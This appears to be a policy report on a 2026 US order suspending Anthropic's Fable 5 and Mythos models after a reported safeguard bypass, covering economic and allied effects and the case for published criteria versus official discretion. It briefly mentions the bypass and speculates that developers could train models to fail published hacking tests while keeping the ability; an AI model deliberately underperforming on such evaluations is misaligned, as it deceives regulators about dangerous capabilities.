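Hammond (2026) reports in a Financial Times story, *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*, that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the order, and then recovered. The company told shareholders that its annualised revenue was $65 billion in July, up from $47 billion in May. Hammond gives no figure for June, so the size of the slowdown is unclear. Card data in Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* show Anthropic retaking the lead from OpenAI in July, which is consistent with a weaker June.

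Customers lost Fable 5 after it had been on sale for three days. The research firm Forrester judged the direct damage limited because companies hadn't had time to build much on the model, according to *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post on the suspension. Customers could also go back to Claude Opus 4.8, which they had been using the week before.

Legion, the legal-technology company that sued, had some developers in Canada. Thubron reports in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* that these developers stayed cut off after Anthropic restored Fable 5 with nationality checks. That can't be right, because Fable 5 was unavailable to everyone until 1 July. The Canadians lost the same access as their American colleagues.

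Legion's competitors lost Fable 5 at the same time it did, which weakens its claim that the harm was existential because it would lose ground to them. The argument would have been much stronger if Anthropic had restored the model only for Americans, since a rival with no foreign staff would then have had an advantage. Legion had also managed without Fable 5 until 9 June. Its account is good evidence that the order disrupted a team of Americans and Canadians, but weak evidence that 18 days without the model could have destroyed the company.

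Some effects outlasted the suspension. McCann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* that customers who used the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for those platforms to restore them after Anthropic's own services came back. Ara Kharazian, chief economist at the payments company Ramp, told the Financial Times that data-retention rules imposed by the administration had also held back Fable 5's adoption. By August the model accounted for only about 11% of what Ramp's customers spent on Anthropic. But analysts and investors mostly blamed the model's price and called political uncertainty secondary.

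### Defenders of software and infrastructure

Axios reported that nearly 150 security leaders had signed the open letter against the order by 16 June. The letter's organiser, the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, said the government had set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research".

Camille Stewart Gloster, a deputy national cyber director under President Biden, said that many companies with access to Mythos were using it to find flaws and test their defences, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). In her view, the order shortened the limited time they had to do this before attackers learned to make full use of similar models. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month, so some of them had barely started.

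Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the infrastructure-security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that the suspension created "a massive imbalance at the worst possible time". He assumed that adversaries already had frontier models or something nearly as good. As of June, that assumption was at best partly true of models anyone could download.

Others in the industry were calmer. Jordan Rae Kelly, a White House cyber official in Trump's first term, expected "some frustration" at the delay. Josh Kamdjou, founder of the email-security company Sublime Security, didn't think Mythos needed restricting yet, but said later models might.

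These people know the work well, and there is little reason to doubt that the order interrupted it. But they didn't say how many flaws went unfound, or name an attack that succeeded because a defender lacked Mythos 5. They also didn't say whether partners could go back to the older Mythos Preview. The order didn't mention the preview, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the company's other models were unaffected. If partners still had the preview, they lost only the improvements Mythos 5 made over it.

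The listed American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after two weeks. A delay that long matters if an attacker finds the same flaw in the meantime, but it matters much less where fixes take months to install anyway.

### Foreign researchers

The order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from both models, but there is very little evidence of how this affected them. Several of the company's best-known people were born abroad, including its co-founder Chris Olah, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and the philosopher Amanda Askell, according to a Reuters report in LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Reuters couldn't establish their citizenship, so the order may not have covered them. Anthropic declined to comment on whether such staff would lose access.

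The press documented that the order covered foreign staff, but did not report that any named researcher stopped a project or left. The restriction on their use of Mythos 5 lasted two weeks. Gloster warned that broad restrictions can slow down teams with foreign engineers and push people towards "workarounds" that are harder to see. An engineer might, for example, borrow an American colleague's account. Her warning is plausible, but it was a prediction about technology companies in general.

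The larger risk is that foreign researchers will choose to work elsewhere. An engineer whose employer lost the right to show her its main product may consider that when she next gets an offer from London or Toronto. It would take at least a year of hiring data to see whether many researchers are choosing jobs elsewhere.

### Allied governments

European officials responded mildly at first. A European Commission spokesperson said the new models could help with cyber-defence but also raised "serious cybersecurity concerns" (Euronews, 2026). The next day Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut*, 2026).

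ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost the prospect of using Mythos 5, which it had not yet started using. The Commission confirmed on 1 July that Anthropic's offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Other accounts of what Europe lost are therefore partly wrong. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists ENISA among the bodies that lost access to Mythos, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the EU as losing the model days after Anthropic offered it.

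The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says ENISA began testing the model in September. The licence requirement had ended on 30 June, so it can directly explain only 18 days of the wait. Officials' continuing role in approving partners might explain some of the rest. The episode also changed how Brussels sought access. The Commission ended up negotiating with the White House about a private company's product.

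Washington told Britain there was "zero chance" of the exemption it wanted, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK's AI Security Institute, although similar American organisations had received it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. The institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month. Neither report shows that the June order influenced Anthropic's decision.

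In August two University of Surrey academics proposed that Britain include loss of access in its national risk registers and procurement terms. They also proposed access guarantees between governments, because a commercial contract can't stop a foreign government from switching off a model. University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) also warns that Chinese open-weight models might not be a reliable backup, because Washington has reportedly considered restricting them at home. If it asked allies to do the same, it would control both their main supply and their backup.

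Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed "over-reliance on certain models" and said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong not to diversify, according to Bloomberg Government's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). Cohere, a Toronto company that markets itself as an alternative to American suppliers, reported a "huge number" of enquiries from businesses and governments. BetaKit's *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models* gives no figures, and enquiries may not lead to contracts. Cohere has signed up the bank RBC and the telecoms company Bell, and Canada's AI minister helped with the Bell deal, according to The Logic, but nothing ties either deal to the order.

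*Dependence Day?* (2026), by the French government's AI and Digital Council, called the order a step towards making cut-offs of foreign services normal. French politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella called for European control of AI, according to *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026). *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (The News International, 2026) reported that French and German intelligence agencies "now partner with European companies". This would be the most concrete response by any ally if the order caused it, but the article appeared only a week after the order, which is very little time for an intelligence agency to choose a supplier.

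The Commission proposed Europe's largest spending plans before the suspension. They are Chips Act 2.0, which seeks €120 billion of investment through 2035, and a law to triple the EU's data-centre capacity. DigiconAsia reports that the suspension demonstrated the dependence these plans are meant to reduce. The suspension may help the plans pass, but negotiations should take 18 to 24 months.

Gordon (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with its cyber-defences. Switching to OpenAI would protect Japan from a dispute between Washington and Anthropic, but not from a restriction on every American model. For the Gulf, the evidence is a forecast by Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research that Middle Eastern countries will try to build their own models. There is no good evidence that the order caused any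 purchase or policy in India.

### Whether customers switched

The data that look worst for Anthropic come from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch easily between hundreds of models. *Quantitative Analysis* compares each developer's share of the text that users sent to models through the service. The first column below covers the week in which Fable 5 launched and became unavailable.

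| Developer | 9–15 June | 23–29 June | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (GLM models) | 0% | 6.7% | +6.7 |
| OpenAI | 2.9% | 4.5% | +1.6 |
| Xiaomi | 14.3% | 15.1% | +0.8 |
| Google | 8.7% | 7.3% | −1.4 |
| DeepSeek | 24.5% | 22.1% | −2.4 |
| Tencent | 13.2% | 10.6% | −2.6 |
| Anthropic | 20.7% | 17.6% | −3.1 |
| MiniMax | 15.6% | 11.3% | −4.3 |

GLM-5.2, a cheap and capable new model, would probably have taken share from everyone even without the order. Z.ai released it on 16 June, four days after the order, at about a tenth of Fable 5's price. The post concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost, but MiniMax, a Chinese developer whose models nobody had suspended, lost more share than Anthropic did.

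The figures have other problems. The post's daily data show that people were using an older GLM model in early June, so Z.ai's starting share should be between 1% and 2%, not zero. Because OpenRouter's total traffic grew, Anthropic also handled roughly a fifth more text in the last week of June than in the week before Fable 5 launched.

The move towards cheap open-weight models also began well before the order. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* reports that Chinese open-weight models grew from a small fraction of OpenRouter's usage in March to more than half by the summer. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), which covers a similar service, found that open-weight models handled 29% of its traffic in June, up from 11% in April. DeepSeek alone handled 22.6%. According to The Decoder, DeepSeek had released a much cheaper model at the end of April. That release explains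 the timing better than the mid-June order does. Anthropic still took 61% of the money spent through Vercel's service.

Ramp's spending data show little sign of a sudden change in June. *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that the share of AI-buying businesses paying for platforms that offer open-weight and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January to 5.8% in June, or about a quarter of a point a month. The share rose another 0.2 points in July, to 6.1%, according to *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. The share of American businesses paying Anthropic grew by 1.1 points in July, to 43.5%, and reached 43.8% in August, according to *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*.

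Some companies did move work away from American models. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Thomson Reuters built a model from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen to review documents, a job it had given to Claude. Thomson Reuters' technology chief talked about cost and specialisation, not the risk of losing access. The legal-technology company Harvey built a model on Kimi K3, but it can't have chosen Kimi K3 as an emergency replacement for Fable 5, because Moonshot released Kimi K3 two weeks after Fable 5 came back.

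The order may have contributed to all this by making companies more willing to try an alternative. But price, new releases and an existing trend can explain the published data without it.

### The case that the cost was worth paying

A defender of the order can point out that the suspension was short, older models kept working and Anthropic's sales recovered within weeks. Anthropic then added a classifier against the reported bypass and promised the government earlier access to its models. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 doesn't seem to have hurt the company much either. Hammond reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 35% in the first part of the third quarter, helped by the model's full launch in July.

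Some early predictions of harm also now look wrong. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated a median value for Anthropic of about $1.1 trillion even after the controls ended. By late August, investors expected the company to go public at a valuation of $2 trillion or more. Bloomberg Government quoted an anonymous lawyer who wondered why any developer would now cooperate voluntarily with the government. Anthropic responded by promising more cooperation, though perhaps partly for fear of another letter.

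The order might also deter careless releases. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) predicted that OpenAI would hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue. He meant this as a criticism, but a government worried about hacking might see that hesitation as the order's purpose. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, wrote that some things matter more than "revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation".

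OpenAI accepted a limited release two weeks later, which is some evidence of deterrence. But it doesn't show that developers became more careful, since OpenAI was responding to a White House request and, as far as anyone knows, hadn't been about to release anything it considered unsafe. Developers could also respond to the cut-off by making models worse at finding flaws, as Stamos and other security experts feared. This would reduce the risk of another order but deprive defenders of a useful tool.

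### How to tell if the harm lasts

Ramp's figures cover American businesses, but the order was aimed at foreigners. A German manufacturer could have dropped Anthropic in June without affecting Ramp's figures. The most useful evidence would be American developers' monthly sales in Europe, Canada and Asia, compared with their domestic sales before and after the order. If foreign sales fell relative to domestic sales and stayed lower, and prices or new models didn't explain the change, the order would be a likely cause.

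A loss of trust in American suppliers would show up in contract terms sooner than in sales. A government might keep buying American models because they are the best available, but require a second supplier or the right to run the model locally. Comparing public tenders from before and after June would show whether more buyers now ask for these terms. Glasswing partners could help measure the effect on defenders by publishing how many flaws they found and fixed each week from May to July. To measure the effect on researchers, it would help to know how many foreign candidates turned down American laboratories and why.

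Even good data might not show much harm yet. The Surrey academics compare the order with American control of GPS. The mere possibility that Washington would deny the signal helped persuade Europe to build its own satellite system, Galileo. If the June order has a similar effect, most of the harm will come years later, after allies have paid for alternatives to the American models they would otherwise have bought.

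## The case for published criteria and the case for discretion

Allies can't tell what would trigger another cut-off, because the US government hasn't published criteria for restricting a model. Its critics want it to do so. There is also a serious case for leaving these decisions to officials' discretion, since the evidence is often secret and the technology changes faster than most rules.

### What the rule of law asks

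The idea that governments should act under rules people know in advance is centuries old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) quotes John Locke, who in 1689 contrasted "established standing Laws, promulgated and known to the People" with "extemporary Arbitrary Decrees". In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller turned the idea into something like a checklist through the story of Rex, a king who tries to reform his country's law and fails in eight ways. Rex first decides each dispute as it comes up, and his subjects can find no pattern in his decisions. He then writes a code but keeps it secret, and his subjects resent being judged by rules they can't read.

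*Declaring Law* (Harmon, 2025) sets out the eight requirements that Fuller drew from these failures. Laws should be general, public, clear, consistent, reasonably stable and possible to obey. They should apply only to future conduct, and officials should apply them as written. Fuller called every departure from these principles "an affront to man's dignity as a responsible agent", because it shows indifference to people's ability to govern themselves. The English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart replied that Fuller had merely listed rules of efficiency, and that a poisoner's rules could meet the same requirements. Their disagreement hardly matters to a developer, because on either view it can't follow a rule it can't read.

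In *The Rule of Law and Its Virtue* (1977), Joseph Raz accepted much of Fuller's list but called the rule of law "just one of the virtues which a legal system may possess". He thought a government could reasonably give up some of it for other goals. He also paid more attention than Fuller to institutions, asking for independent courts, fair hearings and judges who can review what officials do.

Commerce's letter was an order to one company, and Raz's essay discusses orders of that kind. Every legal system needs them, and his examples include a police officer directing traffic and an authority granting a licence. Raz asked that such orders be "guided by open and relatively stable general rules", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him. Some of those rules give an official the power to issue orders, and others tell the official how to use it.

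### How the letter and the framework measure up

The 12 June letter resembles Rex's first failure, and the framework the White House finished in August and kept private resembles his second. The table covers the five requirements most relevant to the dispute.

| Requirement | June letter | August framework |
|---|---|---|
| General | Fails: it named two models from one company | Probably meets it: it reportedly covers a class of models |
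| Public | Fails: people outside learned its terms from the press | Fails: officials shared the details only with selected companies |
| Clear | Partly: the ban was broad but plain, with no test for ending it | Doubtful: officials reportedly left key terms undefined |
| Stable | Fails: Lutnick changed it after two weeks and withdrew it four days later | Too early to judge |
| Applied as written | Doubtful | Outsiders can't check |

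The letter does better on Fuller's other three requirements. It applied only to future exports, and it didn't contradict itself. Anthropic could obey it, but only by cutting off Americans as well, even though the order was about foreigners.

On Raz's account, the problem is the rules behind the letter, not the fact that it named particular models. The military-intelligence regulation lets BIS send a letter if it finds an "unacceptable risk", but gives very little other guidance on when it should. A developer reading the regulation in May could not have guessed that officials would act on a bypass that helped users find flaws in test code.

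The hardest question is whether officials applied the rules as written. Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence as the reason, while officials talked in public about a jailbreak. President Trump had also disclaimed mandatory licensing ten days before Commerce required a licence. The disclaimer didn't limit Commerce's export powers, but a developer that relied on it would have been surprised by the requirement. Fuller wanted people to be able to rely on what officials announce. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the August framework is likewise "voluntary" in name only. Kessler's remark about BIS's "tools" gives that view some support.

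A secret framework can still do some good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that laws instruct officials as well as citizens, and secret laws can still instruct officials. The seven-page framework may well lead officials to treat OpenAI and Google alike, but nobody outside the process can tell whether it does.

The foreign engineers at Anthropic have the kind of dignity Fuller was writing about, even if the company itself arguably does not. They learned on a Friday evening that their employer needed a licence to show them their own work.

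### The case for publication

A developer that knows the test can try to meet it before launch. In June this was impossible, according to an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, because nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in a Politico interview quoted by PYMNTS. Anthropic took less than three weeks to train the classifier that blocked Amazon's technique. If officials had published a standard for safeguards in the spring, the company might have built something similar before it released Fable 5, or known that it had to wait.

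Outside testers need the criteria too. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compared AI developers to banks, whose outside auditors have to understand how regulators define a violation (Rocco, in *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*). An independent laboratory that checks models for dangerous abilities likewise has to know which abilities the government cares about and what level of each it considers too high.

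A published test would also make it harder to treat similar models differently. Rozenshtein called the June order a "standardless export letter". Officials may have been right that no other model passed the bar Mythos had set, but outsiders can't check this because nobody has described the bar. Two weeks later, the White House thought GPT-5.6 was similar to Mythos, but OpenAI got a request, whereas Anthropic had got an order. The difference may have been justified, for example because Anthropic's model was already on sale and OpenAI's wasn't.

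Small developers have a different complaint about unequal treatment. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a coalition letter warning Trump that a framework shared only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions. A start-up that hopes to build a frontier model next year can't plan for a review if only its larger rivals know the terms.

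Publishing criteria also makes favouritism easier to detect. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published two days before the letter arrived, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, but only to address four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He also asked for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, written soon after the order, describes a "cloud of suspicion" that senior officials were picking favourites.

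Officials can write a published criterion to suit a friend, but everyone can read it, and if the government clears a model that plainly fails, a rival can point this out. The argument about whether the June order was revenge for the Pentagon dispute remains unresolved partly because there was no standard to compare the decision with. People had to infer motives from a celebratory post by Hegseth and a denial by Sacks.

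Two critics who make versions of this argument want different things. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the August arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", Nolan reports. He would presumably dislike an open licensing regime too. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill for federal oversight of frontier models, wants a civilian agency to do the job, "where it can be seen and questioned". Her point is mostly about who should decide, but an agency with secret criteria would be hard to question. The coalition letter's signatories also range from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They add that Congress needs to see the framework while it writes its own AI law.

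Published criteria would help allies plan. An essay in Just Security warned that the United States seemed ready to revoke access case by case, and quoted the French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau, who said that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". The essay also cited a national security memorandum, released a week before the order, that told US national security agencies to make sure no company could disable an AI system they depend on without federal knowledge and approval. The order then made Anthropic cut off allied governments in roughly the way the memorandum sought to prevent for US agencies.

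A Danish grid operator could use published criteria to learn whether its kind of use was at risk and how long a restriction could last, and then decide how much to spend on a backup. This would work only if the criteria dealt with foreign users, and even then they wouldn't prevent another cut-off.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in this debate. The order targeted it, and two weeks earlier the administration had threatened it with export controls over another matter, so Amodei may have had his own company in mind when he asked for protection against arbitrary decisions. Anthropic also competes with the other companies his rules would cover. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) expected the essay to bring new accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the proposal that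 accompanied the essay would apply only to companies with large AI revenues or research budgets, which weakens the accusation with respect to start-ups. But mandatory testing would still cost less for a company that already does a lot of safety testing than for a large rival that doesn't.

Others think Anthropic brought the order on itself. Just Security reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering". Even Thierer, who condemned the order, said the company had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature" in Washington. These criticisms are about why officials were alarmed, and they would apply equally if the officials had been following a published rule.

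### The case for discretion

Some dangers require action before the government can write a rule. The German jurist Carl Schmitt argued in the 1920s that parliamentary government wrongly assumes rules can prevail in a crisis. The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule made a related argument in 2010, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups them with Schmitt as writers who think executive decisions must come first when crises keep occurring. AI policy looks a little like that. Lutnick's letter went out the day after Amazon's complaint. If the bypass had been as dangerous as Sacks believed, spending even a week drafting a standard for jailbreaks would have left a working cyber weapon on sale.

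Amodei provides much of the evidence for this argument, although he was arguing for legislation. He writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that in only four years AI models went from struggling with a single line of code to doing most of the programming at the big AI developers. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 within five months, so a rule on models like Mythos 5 that took a year to write would have come after anyone could download a comparable model.

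Secret evidence is another reason to leave decisions to officials. Suppose an intercepted message shows that a Russian intelligence officer has opened an account with an American developer. If officials publicly explain why they are restricting the model, they also reveal to Russian intelligence that its messages are being intercepted. In the lawsuit over the August framework, the government likewise argues that disclosure could damage national security. That is plausible for an intercepted message, but less plausible for every line of a seven-page policy that officials have explained to a group of companies.

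Developers can also design around a published threshold. If the rule covers models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, a developer can stop just short of it. If the rule relies on a known set of hacking problems, a developer can train its model to fail those problems while keeping the underlying ability. Developers already tune models to score higher on public benchmarks, which is one likely reason open-weight models look closer to the frontier on public tests than on private ones. An adversary could also learn from the threshold which abilities worry American officials, and therefore which models are worth stealing.

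The hardest objection to answer is that nobody knows what to put in the rules. Amodei admits that Anthropic has had this problem with its voluntary safety policy. When the company gave itself a fixed list of requirements for future models, he writes, unimportant ones were likely to take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest dangers weren't on the list. A company can rewrite its own policy more easily than Congress can rewrite a statute. Trump's order already has a gap of this kind, because it covers only hacking.

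Legal scholars have long defended discretion for similar reasons. Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, argued in 1969 that no modern government can do without it, and that it lets officials fit a decision to the case in front of them. Legislators also often choose a loose standard, such as a duty to drive at a "reasonable" speed, because they can't foresee every situation. BIS's "unacceptable risk" is such a standard. Fuller himself accepted that general rules don't suit every job of government, and contrasted them with "managerial direction", in which a superior gives instructions to achieve the superior's own goals. Managerial direction describes the Pentagon's relationship with a contractor quite well, but it poorly describes the government's relationship with a company selling its own product to the public.

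Officials have mostly defended particular actions, so readers have to infer the general argument for discretion from those defences. Kessler told the House that BIS doesn't need an interagency process before it sends a letter. Sacks presented the June order as a reluctant last resort that the government would lift as soon as Anthropic fixed the flaw. Later events partly support his account, since Commerce removed the controls within three weeks and Anthropic ended up with a better classifier. Repealing a formal regulation might have taken months.

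These arguments support acting quickly and keeping some facts secret, but little else. Schmitt, Posner and Vermeule give reasons for letting somebody decide in a crisis, but those reasons don't show that the person should never have to explain the decision. Davis's view doesn't support unlimited discretion, because he thought legislation should authorise and structure discretion.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

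On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they said they had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms or describe their methods. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses didn't affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

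This secrecy is easy to defend, because anyone who read the method could start using it against systems that still rely on the old algorithms. The secrecy also need not be permanent, since the method will lose most of its value once those systems have switched. Meanwhile, the people at risk know they need to switch. The NSA had urged the most sensitive American networks on 2 December to "immediately accelerate" their move to the post-quantum standards, and both companies brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027. Those standards are public, so a bank can adopt them and protect itself without knowing how the method works.

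Withholding a standard doesn't protect anyone in this way. Suppose the government decided that any model able to find new weaknesses in widely used cryptography must be reviewed before release. Publishing that rule wouldn't help an attacker break anything. If the government kept the rule secret, a developer with such a model wouldn't know to ask for a review.

The distinction isn't absolute, because publishing a standard at the wrong moment can reveal a danger. If the NSA had announced a new rule about cryptography in November, foreign mathematicians would have guessed that somebody had found something. Even the carefully worded statement in December gave them a reason to look. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency then confirmed that the discovery concerned algorithms now in use. According to a story carried by Bloomingbit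 (2026), the Financial Times narrowed the search a little more by reporting that RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, was not broken. This is a good reason to publish criteria early, since a list of restricted abilities that had included breaking cryptography since 2025 would have revealed nothing new in December.

Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA had also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their statement, though they had restricted access to the findings. If the report is right, the request raises the same questions as the June order did. Other developers might want to know whether it covers them, what counts as cryptography research and when the pause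 would end. The NSA could answer these questions without revealing any weaknesses. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

The episode also offers some support for discretion. As far as anyone knows, the companies went to the government without a published rule requiring it, and private cooperation seems to have worked well. The US also briefed Britain, so it can evidently share a secret with an ally when it wants to.

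### Whether there is a middle way

The coalition letter's signatories accept that there may be good reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but they say the government has "an unequivocal duty" to disclose its standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

Officials could publish criteria without revealing classified evidence. For example, they could publish a rule that restricts any model able to take over a defended company network without human help, and keep secret how they learned that a particular model could do it. Bank regulators already do roughly this, publishing their rules but keeping their ratings of individual banks confidential.

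It deals less completely with developers who design around the test. Schools handle a similar problem by publishing the syllabus and keeping the exam questions secret. AISI took a similar approach to hacking in its public account of The Last Ones, which describes the task and each model's results but wouldn't help a developer fake a low score. If a developer responds to the rule by removing the dangerous ability, the rule has achieved its purpose. Evasion is a problem mainly when the test measures a stand-in for the danger, such as computing power, that a developer can reduce without making the model safer.

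The published test has to be reasonably specific, so that two competent people with the same test results would usually agree on whether to restrict the model. The phrase "unacceptable risk" is already public, but it is too vague to have helped anyone.

A classified annex can hold the remaining details, such as exact scores or the software used in the tests. Trump's order partly follows this approach, since it is public about who designates a covered model but keeps the benchmarks classified. An annex is adequate for a large developer whose cleared staff can read it, but it is little help to a start-up without cleared staff or to a foreign customer. The test itself should therefore be public, and the annex should contain only the details needed to apply it.

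Officials who have to act before they can explain could still explain afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a procedural right to hear reasons that respond to the evidence and arguments. Urgency was a fair excuse for giving Anthropic so few details on 12 June, but only for a fairly short time. Published reasons would also help when technology changes faster than the rules. Judges in common-law countries have built up much of their law by deciding one case at a time and explaining each decision, so that later parties can work out the principle. If Commerce had publicly explained why Amazon's bypass justified an order and why the new classifier was enough to end it, every other developer would have learned something about when orders are imposed and lifted. Commerce can't build up criteria this way if the letters stay private.

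Explanations can be uninformative. An official could write only that a model posed "diversion risks" that had since diminished, which is about as much as Lutnick said when he withdrew the controls.

An order to a developer could lapse after 30 days unless Commerce renewed it with reasons, which would make officials reconsider whether it was still needed. This limit wouldn't have hindered the government in June, since the whole suspension lasted 18 days. The Roman republic gave its dictators emergency power for at most six months, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the modern idea of writing emergency rules in advance to Machiavelli's analysis of them. The encyclopedia also describes the risk that looser emergency law can spread and replace normal law. Officials might renew orders out of habit. A time limit also wouldn't remove the threat of a new order, and Commerce kept the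 right to reimpose its licence requirement.

Independent review is the most demanding of these ideas. A judge or a panel with security clearances could read the classified evidence and decide whether it met the test, without publishing any of it. Amodei suggests that a government agency or approved private organisations should assess models before the government blocks one. Private evaluators would need protection from pressure by the developers they assess, particularly if those developers pay them, and an agency would need the same protection from the White House. The review can come after the order, which makes speed less of an obstacle. In June, a reviewer could have started on the Monday by comparing Amazon's report with the NSA's assessment and Anthropic's tests of other models.

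That reviewer would still have needed a standard for judging the evidence. Most judges would defer to the officials if asked only whether the risk was "unacceptable", so review does little good without a more exact test written in advance.

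## Rules that have been published or proposed

BIS has written precise criteria before, including some for software that almost everyone uses. Its rules on encryption, AI chips and approved foreign buyers contain much of what a published rule on model access would need. A bill in Congress would add a temporary emergency power.

### The encryption exception

In the early 1990s an American company needed a State Department licence for nearly every foreign sale of strong encryption. Key length is a rough measure of strength, because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. Officials readily approved mass-market software with 40-bit keys, so Netscape offered a 40-bit version of its browser abroad and kept the stronger version for the United States. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message from the 40-bit version in eight days.

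Commerce took over export controls on most civilian encryption in 1996 and loosened the rules in stages. In January 2000 it replaced most individual licences with a published exception, now section 740.17 of the EAR. Companies could then sell encryption of any strength to most private customers abroad after a single technical review.

Today the main encryption entry on the control list starts at keys longer than 56 bits for the most common type of encryption, so an engineer can usually tell whether it covers her product. What her company has to do next depends on how sensitive the product is:

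- For an ordinary business program, the company classifies the product itself and reports it to BIS once a year.
- For encryption chips and programmers' toolkits, it sends BIS a technical questionnaire and may ship 30 days later unless BIS puts the request on hold.
- For equipment that runs large networks, it answers the same questionnaire but still needs a licence to sell to many foreign governments.

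Customers in more than 30 friendly countries, including Denmark, don't have to wait out the 30 days. The exception doesn't cover sales to Cuba, Iran or North Korea.

Under this system a company can go ahead if BIS does nothing, whereas the June letter barred Anthropic from serving any foreign customer until BIS acted.

The old controls did damage long after Commerce loosened them. Many websites still supported the weak "export-grade" keys, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers, including those in the United States, into using them. If a government makes companies build a weaker version for foreigners, its own citizens may end up using it too.

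Encryption was also easier to regulate than AI models are, because the length of a key is easy to look up. A model's hacking ability has to be tested, and the result can change when a user finds a better way to prompt the model.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the only American rule so far to restrict the weights of frontier models as a class. Its control-list entry, 4E091, covered models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. A machine doing a billion billion operations a second would need about three years to do that many.

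BIS required a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world. A related provision extended the control to some weights produced abroad with American technology, according to *The Parting Blow*, a guide to the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. In its *AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS also told cloud companies to treat it as a warning sign if certain customers headquartered abroad wanted help training a model that large.

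BIS made two large exemptions, for open-weight models and for closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. The control would therefore have loosened automatically as open-weight models improved. Companies headquartered in 18 allied countries and territories, again including Denmark, could receive weights under a licence exception if they met its conditions. BIS would generally have refused applications to send weights to anyone else.

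The rule did not restrict remote use. The bank in Copenhagen could have queried any American model without a licence, and so could a company in Beijing if the developer was willing to serve it.

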